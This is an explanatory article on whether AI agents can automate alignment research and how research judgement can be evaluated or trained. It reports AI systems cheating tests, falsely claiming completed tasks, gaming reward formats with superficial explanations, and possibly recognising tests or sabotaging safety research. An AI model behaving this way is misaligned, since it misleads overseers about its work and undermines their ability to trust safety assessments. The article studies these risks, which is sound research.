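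*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a small study in which agents also chose the question, found a similar pattern. Two AI models reviewed five of the agents' papers. On a five-point scale, they gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the paper's design made its main answer partly predictable. No people graded these papers, so this is weaker evidence than the shadow evaluations.

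### Can pass-or-fail grading hide progress?

Rejection doesn't show whether a paper was hopeless or nearly good enough, so agents could improve for years before anyone accepted their work. In a small exercise that shows how this can happen, one researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Each model had three attempts.

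The experiment is a debate about which handwritten digit a picture shows. A judge sees only six pixels of it. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. A working version needs a judge trained on a few pixels and two debaters that search for good moves.

The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version. Almost every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed overall, while most attempts from GPT-5 onward succeeded. But models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. Some of the last failures, by GPT-4.1 and o3, were very close, with code that looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater help its opponent.

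Simple arithmetic can produce this kind of jump. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Going from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but it would hardly appear in a count of complete successes. The early attempts also show why a task can seem impossible to train on, since GRPO learns nothing from a pass-or-fail check that every attempt fails.

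The exercise covers one task, with three attempts per model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already done the experiment, so the researcher could list what a correct version needed, an advantage that new research lacks. Writing such a list for the two shadow evaluations would have required knowing which approach would work.

People can still write criteria in advance for parts of open research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked scientists to judge AI-written papers that followed up their own work, and compared their criticisms with criteria written beforehand. On whether a paper had achieved its assigned goal, assessments based on the criteria matched the scientists' every time, with an interval of 91% to 100%. On two other questions, agreement averaged 80% and 69%. The scientists also judged whether the paper came near the quality or impact of their original, and criteria written in advance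 seem less reliable for judgements like that. The criteria had covered 97% and 89% of the scientists' points on those two questions, so most of the disagreement was apparently about how well a paper had done, not about what to look for.

Partial scores can also make an agent look closer to success than it is. Suppose a task has 14 requirements, and an agent meets each of the first 13 in 99% of attempts. The last requirement is to find a new approach after the first one fails, which the agent does in only 10% of attempts. On average it meets 93% of the requirements, but it meets all 14 in only about 9% of attempts. If it isn't getting better at the last requirement, further progress on the other 13 will barely raise its success rate.

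The shadow evaluations fit this example fairly well, since the agents did the engineering and failed mainly at changing direction. They can't show whether agents are getting better at this. The trial runs offer a hint of progress, since Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced work so much worse that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send it to the graders. To measure progress at changing direction, researchers would have to give successive models the same unpublished questions and grade that skill separately each time.

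## Why do plans to automate alignment research depend on judging research?

Some alignment researchers hope AI agents will eventually do most of the research needed to make far more capable AI systems safe. In mid-2023, OpenAI set up a team for this, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. They gave themselves four years to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

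Agents can now run alignment experiments for days, as Anthropic's studies of automated alignment researchers showed. But plans to automate alignment research also need someone who can tell which results would make the next AI system safe.

### How each system would help make the next one safe

Bowkis and colleagues describe a general version of the plan, in which a developer builds a series of increasingly capable agents, numbered from 0.

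1. The developer builds Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and confirms that it can be trusted.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on alignment techniques for Agent 1 and collect evidence about how well the techniques work.
3. The researchers combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely Agent 1 is to be safe.
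4. If the estimate is high enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, including on the research and the assessment for Agent 2.

People hand over more of the research in each round. At first they choose the research directions and write the assessments themselves. Later, agents propose new lines of research, invent measures of success and write more of the assessments, while people evaluate the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. The hope is that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the earlier agent can do the research needed to align the later one.

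An overall safety assessment, whether it is a formal argument, a risk report or just one person's judgement, should be calibrated. This means that about 99 in 100 systems judged 99% likely to be safe should turn out to be safe. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days, but a developer will have only a handful of AI systems to check against, and one wrong assessment could be catastrophic.

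The research can also fail without misleading anyone. If nobody finds a way to align Agent 1, the developer at least knows not to deploy it. Bowkis and colleagues focus on cases where the assessment looks convincing but is wrong. Deliberate sabotage by the agents would make all of this harder, but the arguments below don't depend on it.

### Is research easier to check than to do?

In March 2022, Leike proposed the basic idea that people would only need to align an AI system well enough for it to make more progress on alignment than they could, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), published that December, Leike argued that this was a more modest goal, that language models would become smart enough to help, and that researchers could improve their methods step by step.

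The case also relies on evaluation being easier than generation. Leike calls this a very general principle and says it holds for alignment research too. For example, checking that two large primes multiply to a given number takes an instant, but finding them from that number can take years. A reviewer may need only an afternoon to see that a paper's main comparison was unfair, even if the paper took months to write. If alignment research works this way, a laboratory could have AI write a million proposals, and its researchers would only need to recognise a good one.

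In the LessWrong discussion of Leike's March post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter objected that selecting strategies that look promising to a reviewer also selects strategies that fool the reviewer. Another replied that it was very unclear how big a problem this would be for alignment research.

Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, 40 of them sound. Reviewers approve 90% of the sound papers and 10% of the flawed ones, so they approve 42 papers, 6 of them flawed. The developer then trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts. The agent still writes only 40 sound papers out of 100, but it learns to make flawed papers more convincing, and reviewers now approve half of those. They approve 66 papers in total, 30 of them flawed. If the agent had instead learned to write 70 sound papers, the reviewers would also have approved 66, but only 3 would have been flawed. The developer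 therefore can't tell from the approval rate whether the research improved.

Leike's argument therefore holds only if reviewers, with whatever AI help they have, can keep telling sound work from flawed work while agents learn from their verdicts. It also depends on timing, and another question in the LessWrong discussion was whether companies would build systems that need new alignment ideas before an AI researcher could supply those ideas.

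The record of human reviewers isn't very encouraging. NeurIPS reviewers were better at finding weak papers than at identifying the best ones, and in a study by Baig and colleagues, researchers comparing proposals agreed only slightly more often than chance before discussing them. But both groups judged mainly from documents, whereas a laboratory can repeat an experiment before relying on the result.

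In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers a reply in Leike's defence, that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must already believe that people can recognise a solution. But Carlsmith notes that people usually judge a colleague's work partly by what they know about the colleague, such as whether they are honestly trying to get the right answer. Similarly, a detective has less reason to believe a detailed, consistent alibi if the suspect could easily have invented it. Reviewers know less about an AI agent's aims and habits than about a colleague's, so they may have to check its research more closely.

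### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith suggests developers begin with the parts of alignment research that are easiest to check. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes biology, physics and mathematics, the questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was useful or an interpretation fits the data. Further experiments or formal proofs can still help settle these. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the long-term future, people can do little more than think and argue.

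These categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could check it against experiments and mathematics.

Alignment research includes all three kinds. A lab can measure how often a model flatters its users and try to reduce it. Researchers can find that a model trained to write insecure code also behaves badly in other ways, then run more experiments to learn why. But deciding which dangers to prepare for, or whether a body of evidence justifies deploying a system, is largely conceptual work.

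Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, do a huge amount of it, and use it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For example, agents could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people find them. The experimenters know where the mistakes are, so they can measure whether the assistance works. People could still oversee the automated research, letting it run at full speed and stepping in only when they found a problem.

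For automated alignment research to work, experiments have to rule out wrong ideas about alignment about as well as they rule out wrong ideas in biology. Methods that help people find planted mistakes also have to work on arguments where nobody knows whether there is a mistake. And developers need enough time, computing power and feedback from experts, who are scarce in such a young field.

The plan would also be circular if building a good AI researcher required a lot of conceptual research that only such an AI could do. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't, just as building an AI physicist might not require doing much physics.

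Commercial pressure may help, because companies also want AI to design products, plan business strategy and look for cures for cancer, and all of these need better ways to evaluate work that has no simple score. But a failed product usually does less harm than a false assurance of safety. Companies may also automate AI development well before they automate biology, so solutions from other fields could come too late.

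Even if all this goes well, someone has to combine the experimental results into an accurate estimate of the risk from the next system. Carlsmith accepts that this is partly conceptual work, so starting with experiments doesn't remove the need for it.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people and agents could both get the safety assessment wrong without noticing. One reason is that researchers have to judge a very capable system's alignment from proxies. For now, they can reliably test their techniques only on models weaker than people. Those models are relatively easy to catch because they often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, but the gap between current models and superintelligence is much larger.

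Other sciences also rely on fallible judgement, but researchers usually correct mistaken ideas when they build on them and find that they fail. This works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the failure that exposes a mistake could be catastrophic.

Any mistakes that survive review will be ones that reviewers are bad at catching. This applies to human research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the problem to be worse with agents. Training puts more pressure on agents than on people to produce work that reviewers approve of. Agents also make mistakes that people are unlikely to make. For instance, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could work out the test's purpose from the name. Models can also identify an author from subtle features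 of a text, so they might recognise a test from details that no reviewer would think to check.

Reviewers may have to rush because there is so much research to judge. An argument that a superintelligent system is safe might also use concepts that people can't follow. If an agent invents a flawed measure of alignment, every method that later agents develop to improve scores on that measure can inherit the flaw.

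Current models sometimes produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29% of the time. The figures show that these models tend to mislead when a task can't be completed honestly. They don't measure how often misleading research gets past experts, because evaluators detected these cases.

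### When ten results are worth little more than one

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when each paper behind it states its uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one agent, each giving evidence that the next agent is safe. The papers might all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading in the same way.

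Suppose each result is three times as likely if the new agent is safe as if it is unsafe. Ten independent results would then favour safety by 59,049 (3^10) to 1.

Now suppose all ten results share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe agent produces favourable results just as often as a safe one. If it is true, each favourable result is still three times as likely from a safe agent. For *n* favourable results, the ratio in favour of safety becomes

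1 / (0.2 + 0.8/3^n).

For ten results, this is about 5 to 1.

| Favourable results | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10^47 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

If the developer initially thought the agent was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, ten independent results would leave a 1 in 59,050 chance that it was unsafe. With the shared assumption, the chance would be 1 in 6.

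Even 5 to 1 could be too high, because it holds only if a false assumption makes favourable results exactly as common as they normally are for a safe agent. Suppose a safe agent normally passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30%, but both always pass when the assumption is false. Ten passes then favour safety by only about 2.4 to 1.

In the main example, further results that share the assumption cannot raise the ratio above 5, however many there are. One equally strong result that doesn't depend on the assumption would raise it to 15. If testing the assumption reduced the chance that it is false to 2%, the original ten results would favour safety by about 50 to 1.

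In practice, nobody gives the researchers the 20% figure or a full list of shared assumptions. Copies of an agent have the same training, human reviewers share biases, and many papers use the same methods. A shared assumption can also suddenly stop being true. For example, many results might assume that a model can't influence its own training, and they would all become unreliable once a model learned to do so. A laboratory could base its assessment on a few key papers, but then it would have to trust whoever selected them.

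Researchers can also give AI-written work less weight. If they correctly put the chance of a shared flaw at 20%, they will conclude that the odds are 5 to 1, and a great deal of research will have added little confidence. If they put the chance at 1% when it is really 20%, they will think the odds are about 100 to 1 and may deploy a system they shouldn't.

### Capabilities research gets safer feedback

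Poor feedback on alignment matters more if the same problem doesn't slow down AI development as a whole, and Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that it may not. In the note, written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Griffin points out that people trying to make AI more capable can usually try an idea, see the result and adjust without much danger.

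More direct feedback often carries more risk. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe, but researchers may learn little about how it affects patients. Testing it on patients is more informative but could kill them. A company training AI to make money could start with a simulated trading account, then use a real one, and eventually reward the AI for increasing the value of a whole business. Each step is more direct and carries more financial and legal risk, but a reckless company could try even the last step several times.

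This gives developers some feedback on fuzzy tasks too. It is hard to say whether a document about company culture is good, but a company can see what happens to its profits. Developers can eventually see whether a research idea for making AI more capable improves benchmark scores. But an alignment team can't release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and update the system. Griffin is claiming only that feedback on capabilities is fairly safe to collect, not that making AI more capable is safe.

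Alignment research could therefore fall behind even if AI speeds up both kinds of research. Suppose AI made easily checked work ten times faster and left everything else unchanged. If 90% of capabilities research were easy to check, capabilities research would become about 5.3 times faster. If only half of alignment research were easy to check, alignment research would become about 1.8 times faster. These shares are only illustrative, and Griffin notes that progress in the two fields has no common unit. The outcome depends on whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI reaches that level.

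Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) describes how this could lead to disaster. The post criticises research on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to cause harm, because Wentworth thinks plausible but useless research is a more likely problem. In his example, a company builds a roughly human-level AI system and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks fine at first glance but doesn't work. The alignment team can't safely test it, mistakes it for a solution and lets the company go ahead.

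Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal might not help, because finding an argument that convinces a particular group of researchers can be easier than solving the problem. Even if someone correctly shows that the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, its research can still be wrong.

An AI system whose alignment ideas only sound good might have equally poor ideas for improving AI. Griffin's argument suggests how it could still help build a superintelligence. When an idea for improving a model doesn't work, developers see that in the benchmark scores and try another. A bad alignment idea may never face a test like that.

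Wentworth bases this scenario on how laboratories behave today and does not measure how likely it is. So far, experts have caught poor AI research when they knew the subject well. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, the original researchers rejected both of the AI-written papers. But they had spent months on the same questions, an advantage nobody would have when judging a completely new approach to aligning superintelligence.

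### How far do the replies answer these concerns?

One reply to Griffin is that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. A laboratory that refused AI help would still rely on human research, which has hidden errors of its own. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but they expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Their reasons are plausible, though they don't offer measurements comparing hidden errors in human and AI research. Speed could also matter, since copies of one agent might repeat a mistake in thousands of papers before anyone noticed.

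Gradual progress could give researchers more chances to correct mistakes. A commenter on Griffin's note observes that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as companies release them more often. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can gradually improve their safeguards as their models improve. Leike recalls in the 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on software tests and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Developers could see these problems and work on them in later models, and Leike now thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

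Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if each assessment also becomes more reliable. If four large steps each have an independent 10% chance of a wrong assessment, the chance of at least one is 34%. For twenty small steps with a 2% chance each, it is 33%. Small steps also help if a wrong assessment leads to a minor failure that people can notice and fix. But they lose this advantage once a system can hide its failures or cause irreversible harm.

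The comparison with ordinary science fits most of the experimental work that agents do now. Alignment researchers even have some advantages over neuroscientists, because they can inspect and change a model's internals and often repeat experiments quickly.

Wentworth doubts that results from today's models will hold even for moderately different systems. A future model might, for example, write so much reasoning before it answers that it resembles the records of a whole society. People couldn't read it all, and short extracts would make little sense without the rest. Some parts might discuss deception even if the model as a whole behaved well. A technique that detects bad intentions in today's much shorter reasoning might not work on such a model.

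Carlsmith's case for automating experimental work is therefore stronger than the case for relying on that work to predict how a superintelligence will behave. Bowkis and colleagues show that a convincing safety assessment could be badly wrong, but not how often this would happen.

### Who chooses research directions now?

In published alignment work, people still choose the main questions. Bowkis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that human researchers currently create the measures of alignment and agents try to improve them. In Anthropic's August study, researchers chose the ten alignment failures and agents looked for ways to reduce them. The study says leading laboratories may "eventually" let agents automate alignment research, which suggests they hadn't yet done so.

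In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, written in March, Africa (2026) expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running an experiment with clear instructions, within 6 to 12 months, but expected choosing research directions to be among the last parts of alignment research that AI takes over. The note draws partly on internal evidence from the AI Security Institute.

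Turning a vague concern into a precise question would take longer. For example, researchers might want to define a kind of deception clearly enough to know whether a test measures it. Africa thought AI could perhaps double productivity on such work by suggesting definitions, but didn't expect a major change within 18 months. This work already limits progress, since three of the five research programmes Africa considered had, by their own account, not found the right precise questions.

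Africa had heard second-hand that Anthropic encourages its staff to have AI do as much of their work as possible, with shared documents and tools to help. This would speed up research without necessarily letting AI choose its direction. Africa's forecast about strategic judgement rests mostly on what people at the laboratories had not claimed. These people expected to automate much of the experimental work, but Africa found little evidence that AI could set research agendas. One person suggested that people's judgement might be no better than AI's by the end of 2026, which Africa called highly speculative.

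People may also hand over some influence without deciding to. When an agent chooses which behaviours to test and how to present the results, it affects what the researchers learn and what they decide to study next. If agents run most of the experiments, people could still officially choose the research direction but see only the options that agents bring them.

Africa recommends spending less on people who carry out experiments and more on researchers with good judgement, because better choices become more valuable as experiments become cheaper. According to Africa, Carlsmith thinks independent lines of evidence can make a safety case reasonably easy to verify. If so, Africa's advice would matter less, but researchers would still have to judge whether the lines of evidence are independent.

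## Can research judgement be trained when the true outcome is unknown?

Nobody yet knows how a new research direction will turn out, and an agent trained only on experts' approval would learn the experts' mistakes too. Developers therefore look for training signals in finished research, citations, a small number of expert reviews, debates between models, and tasks that a program can score.

### Learning from finished research

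A developer can take a finished project, hide its result, ask a model to predict it and reward correct predictions. Wen, Si and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan used much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. For each pair, the model reads a research goal and descriptions of the two ideas, without results, names or dates, and predicts which idea scored higher.

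As in the study by Wen, Si and colleagues, the model has to judge each pair correctly in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 20% before training and 77% afterwards. GPT-5 scored 61% without this training. Even on the pairs with the closest results, the trained model was right 71% of the time.

The 77% may be too high because of leakage, meaning that the model already had information about the answers. Pre-training data includes much of the published literature, so models may have memorized results they are supposed to predict. Mule and colleagues also divided the ideas from each period between training and testing, instead of training on older ideas and testing on newer ones. A model tested on a 2019 method could therefore have learned from 2021 papers which techniques later proved better, information that someone choosing a research direction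 in 2019 wouldn't have had.

The cleanest way to prevent leakage is to test a model only on results that appeared after its training data ends. The study's closest test to this used 705 pairs from outside language processing, with results from 2024 or later. The model that scored 77% on the main test scored 46% on this one, the same as GPT-5, and the best trained version scored 49%. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the new pairs also came from a different field and included near-ties. Some leakage is still possible in this test, since models released in 2025 may have been trained on papers from 2024.

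The best small model scored 67% on 1,750 pairs that Wen, Si and colleagues had collected independently. That is well above chance but below the 77% that Wen's trained system reached on a similar set.

Published work is also a biased sample of the ideas people try. Suppose researchers try 100 simple methods and 100 complicated ones. The simple methods produce 40 large gains and 40 small ones, and the complicated methods produce 20 of each. Researchers publish every simple method that produces a gain, but they publish a complicated method only if its gain is large, because few people want a complicated method for a small gain. In the published papers, half of the simple methods and all of the complicated ones produced large gains. A model trained on those papers would learn to rate complicated methods above simple ones, although simple methods are twice as likely to produce a large gain.

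Mule and colleagues found signs of another shortcut. On the easiest pairs, nearly all the trained models did better when the newer idea had won. Newer methods often win on leaderboards, but favouring them doesn't help in choosing between two proposals written at the same time. One version, trained to explain its choices, gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Another stopped explaining its choices but still received the reward for the right format. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Rewarding correct predictions can therefore improve a model's choices without producing reasons that a person could check.

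### Using citations as the reward

Citations provide far more labels than leaderboards do. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers. Each pair came from the same field and period, and one paper had clearly more citations. They trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts alone. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter version's accuracy on unseen pairs from 70% to 83%, under the same both-orders rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 82% without this training.

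The judge learned more than which names and topics attract citations, because training still improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers came from the same researcher or had closely matching topics. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. The main version was right 83% of the time on papers from 2025, after the training data ended. Those papers had been collecting citations for less than two years, so this result reflects early attention. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers start slowly.

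They then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. The model writes a group of *G* ideas, the judge compares every pair, and idea *i* earns

r_i = (number of other ideas it beats) / (G − 1).

If an idea beats five of the other seven in a group of eight, it earns a reward of 5/7, or 0.71. Eight ideas can't all win the same number of comparisons, so GRPO always has a difference to learn from. But this also means the best of eight useless ideas earns a good reward.

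Tong and colleagues had three AI models compare ideas from their trained model with ideas from the same model before training. A majority of the three preferred the trained model's idea for 81.5% of 200 papers. The figure was still 73% when the training was repeated with a judge that hadn't learned from citations, so most of the improvement didn't depend on them. However, nobody carried out these ideas, and in an earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, ratings given before ideas were carried out were a poor guide to how they turned out.

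Citations are also weak evidence about whether a safety claim is true, because a convenient but flawed test of honesty could collect hundreds of them. This evidence might get weaker if AI agents write a large share of papers, because they would also supply many of the citations. Two later papers, *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), aim to learn the taste of individual researchers instead. A laboratory could then choose whose taste to copy, but it would still need to know which researchers have good judgement.

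### Making expert reviews go further

Experts can sometimes judge one piece of work well but don't have time to judge the many thousands that training produces. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to solve this with a cheap proxy judge. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train the model on the proxy judge's scores until the expert's scores stop improving.
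2. Collect written reviews from the expert on the model's latest work.
3. Use those reviews to update the proxy judge, then continue training.

One experiment trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. The other gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 a real proposal for alignment research and trained it to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. In both, the proxy judge started as a copy of the model being trained, and a stronger Claude model served as the expert.

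To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on roughly 100,000 of the expert's scores. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods achieved.

| Method | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy judge given the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
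| Proxy judge's instructions revised after expert reviews | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy judge trained on expert reviews | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

For plans, revising the instructions was no better than leaving them unchanged, but training the proxy judge on reviews recovered the whole gain. The written criticism mattered most. In the story experiment, a proxy judge trained only on the expert's numbers stopped being useful within 200 training steps after each update. A proxy judge trained on the criticism alone did as well as one trained on both.

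The reviews also have to cover work that the model wrote while being trained against the proxy. Ye and Benton restarted the story training from the beginning with proxy judges from different rounds. A judge given reviews of only the original model's stories didn't recover the full gain, but judges from the next two rounds, which were also given reviews of the trained model's stories, recovered it.

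A developer would like to know whether a proxy judge is good enough before using computing power on training. Ye and Benton tested a measure called advantage correlation. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score for all the model's attempts at that task, much as in GRPO. Suppose the proxy judge gives four plans 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the expert gives them 60, 70, 50 and 40. The advantages are 15, 5, −5 and −15 for the proxy judge and 5, 15, −5 and −15 for the expert, so their correlation is 0.8. The expert is ten points stricter on average, but this doesn't affect the result because each judge's average is subtracted.

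The measure comes from a simple approximation. Training makes each output more likely in proportion to its proxy advantage, so for a small update,

change in expert's average score ≈ η × average of (A_expert × A_proxy),

where *η* is the size of the update. If the correlation is positive, the expert's score should rise.

Advantage correlation was useful for choosing between proxy judges made in the same way, since those with higher correlations usually led to better results. It predicted much less reliably whether a particular training run would help. The expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was positive, and a related estimate made during training nearly always predicted improvement, even when the score was dropping. The correlation describes what the model writes now, but training pushes the model towards things it rarely wrote before. Ye and Benton suggest that failures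 such as incoherent or overlong answers can also appear suddenly, which an approximation for small updates would miss. Measuring the correlation well takes about 1,000 expert scores, and the measurement has to be repeated as training goes on.

The savings may not be enough to make the reviews practical for human experts. A tenth of 100,000 reviews is still 10,000, which would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work at half an hour each. The experiments had only one or two runs per method, and human experts would probably be less consistent than a Claude model.

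A more basic limit is that recovering 100% of the gain only means satisfying the expert as well as direct training would. Nobody ran the planned experiments, so the study can't show that the plans improved in any other way. If an expert systematically prefers the wrong kind of experiment, the proxy judge will learn that preference from fewer reviews than direct training would need.

### Splitting a judgement or debating it

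When a question is too hard for any expert to judge as a whole, a developer can split it into smaller questions. Someone assessing whether a new agent is safe might ask separately whether an experiment was fair, whether its result would hold for a stronger model, and how much that result matters for the new agent. People or models answer these questions, and a procedure combines the answers.

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried with handwritten digits, can find the part of an argument that most needs checking. The debaters narrow their disagreement until a judge can settle it by looking at a single point. This suits a mathematical proof well, because one false step defeats it. But an argument that an AI system is safe usually rests on many uncertain results, and perhaps no single one is decisive.

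The smaller questions can lack clear answers too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment is when it used a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about this part as much as about the original question. Splitting the question can still help, but each part may have to be much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose a person would judge the whole question correctly 60% of the time, and an error in any of ten independent parts would make the answer wrong. To do as well by splitting the question, the person would have to be right on each part about 95% of the time.

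Correct answers to all the parts of a problem may still not combine into a correct whole, because results that share an assumption provide less evidence together than they seem to. A judge who compared the results two at a time would miss some of these connections. For example, someone could toss two fair coins and record whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research results can be connected in the same way, and that no existing method of splitting up or debating a problem handles such connections satisfactorily.

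Recent tests of debate have used questions with known answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 paper, covers ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each of 100 narrower questions, one debater defended a true statement and the other a false one. Some judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic. People corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models didn't. A developer who uses a weak model as the judge to save expert time may therefore lose much of the benefit of debate.

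*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about AI judges. It finds that debate helps when a stronger model is trained on rewards from a weaker model, which judges whether the stronger model's answers are correct. The paper also describes earlier work on four supervision games, in which debate did best for a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

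Another option is to drop debate's fixed sides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two expert models work together for up to five turns to find the truth, and a weaker judge then decides. This might suit research better than debate, since neither model has to defend a position despite evidence against it. But two models with the same training could agree on a mistake.

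These tests resemble research because the judge lacks the experts' knowledge. But the experimenter knows the correct answer, whereas nobody knows which of two research directions will matter in ten years.

### Hoping that skill transfers

Developers may not need to train research judgement directly if models acquire it from tasks that a program can score. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expects reinforcement learning to produce more general abilities as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, just as early language models became more general when they were trained on more varied text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and did poorly on other kinds, but GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the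 web and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by working out the pattern.

Dario Amodei said that models' skills were already transferring substantially to tasks whose results can't be checked. He was still less sure about these tasks than about coding, and gave as examples planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. In the less successful future he described, models master everything that can be checked, and many of those skills transfer to other tasks, but incompletely. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, mostly agrees and adds that models often work well on tasks they weren't trained on, though less well than on tasks they were.

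There is fairly good evidence that training on checkable tasks improves performance on other checkable tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks with hidden tests. Its success rate rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six other coding benchmarks. On one of these, made up of multi-hour building projects, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. This is encouraging for long software projects, but a program can score all six benchmarks, and the training had rewarded the new behaviour the researchers found.

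*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to a fuzzier skill, open-ended conversation. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the kind of prompt and the kind of reward separately. The reward was either an automatic check of the final answer or a score from a reward model trained on people's preferences. The conversation column shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, after adjusting for length.

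| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Automatic check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Several subjects | Automatic check | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. More checkable data didn't close the gap, since an existing model trained on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3%. A model trained only on conversation did about as well at mathematics as one trained on mathematics.

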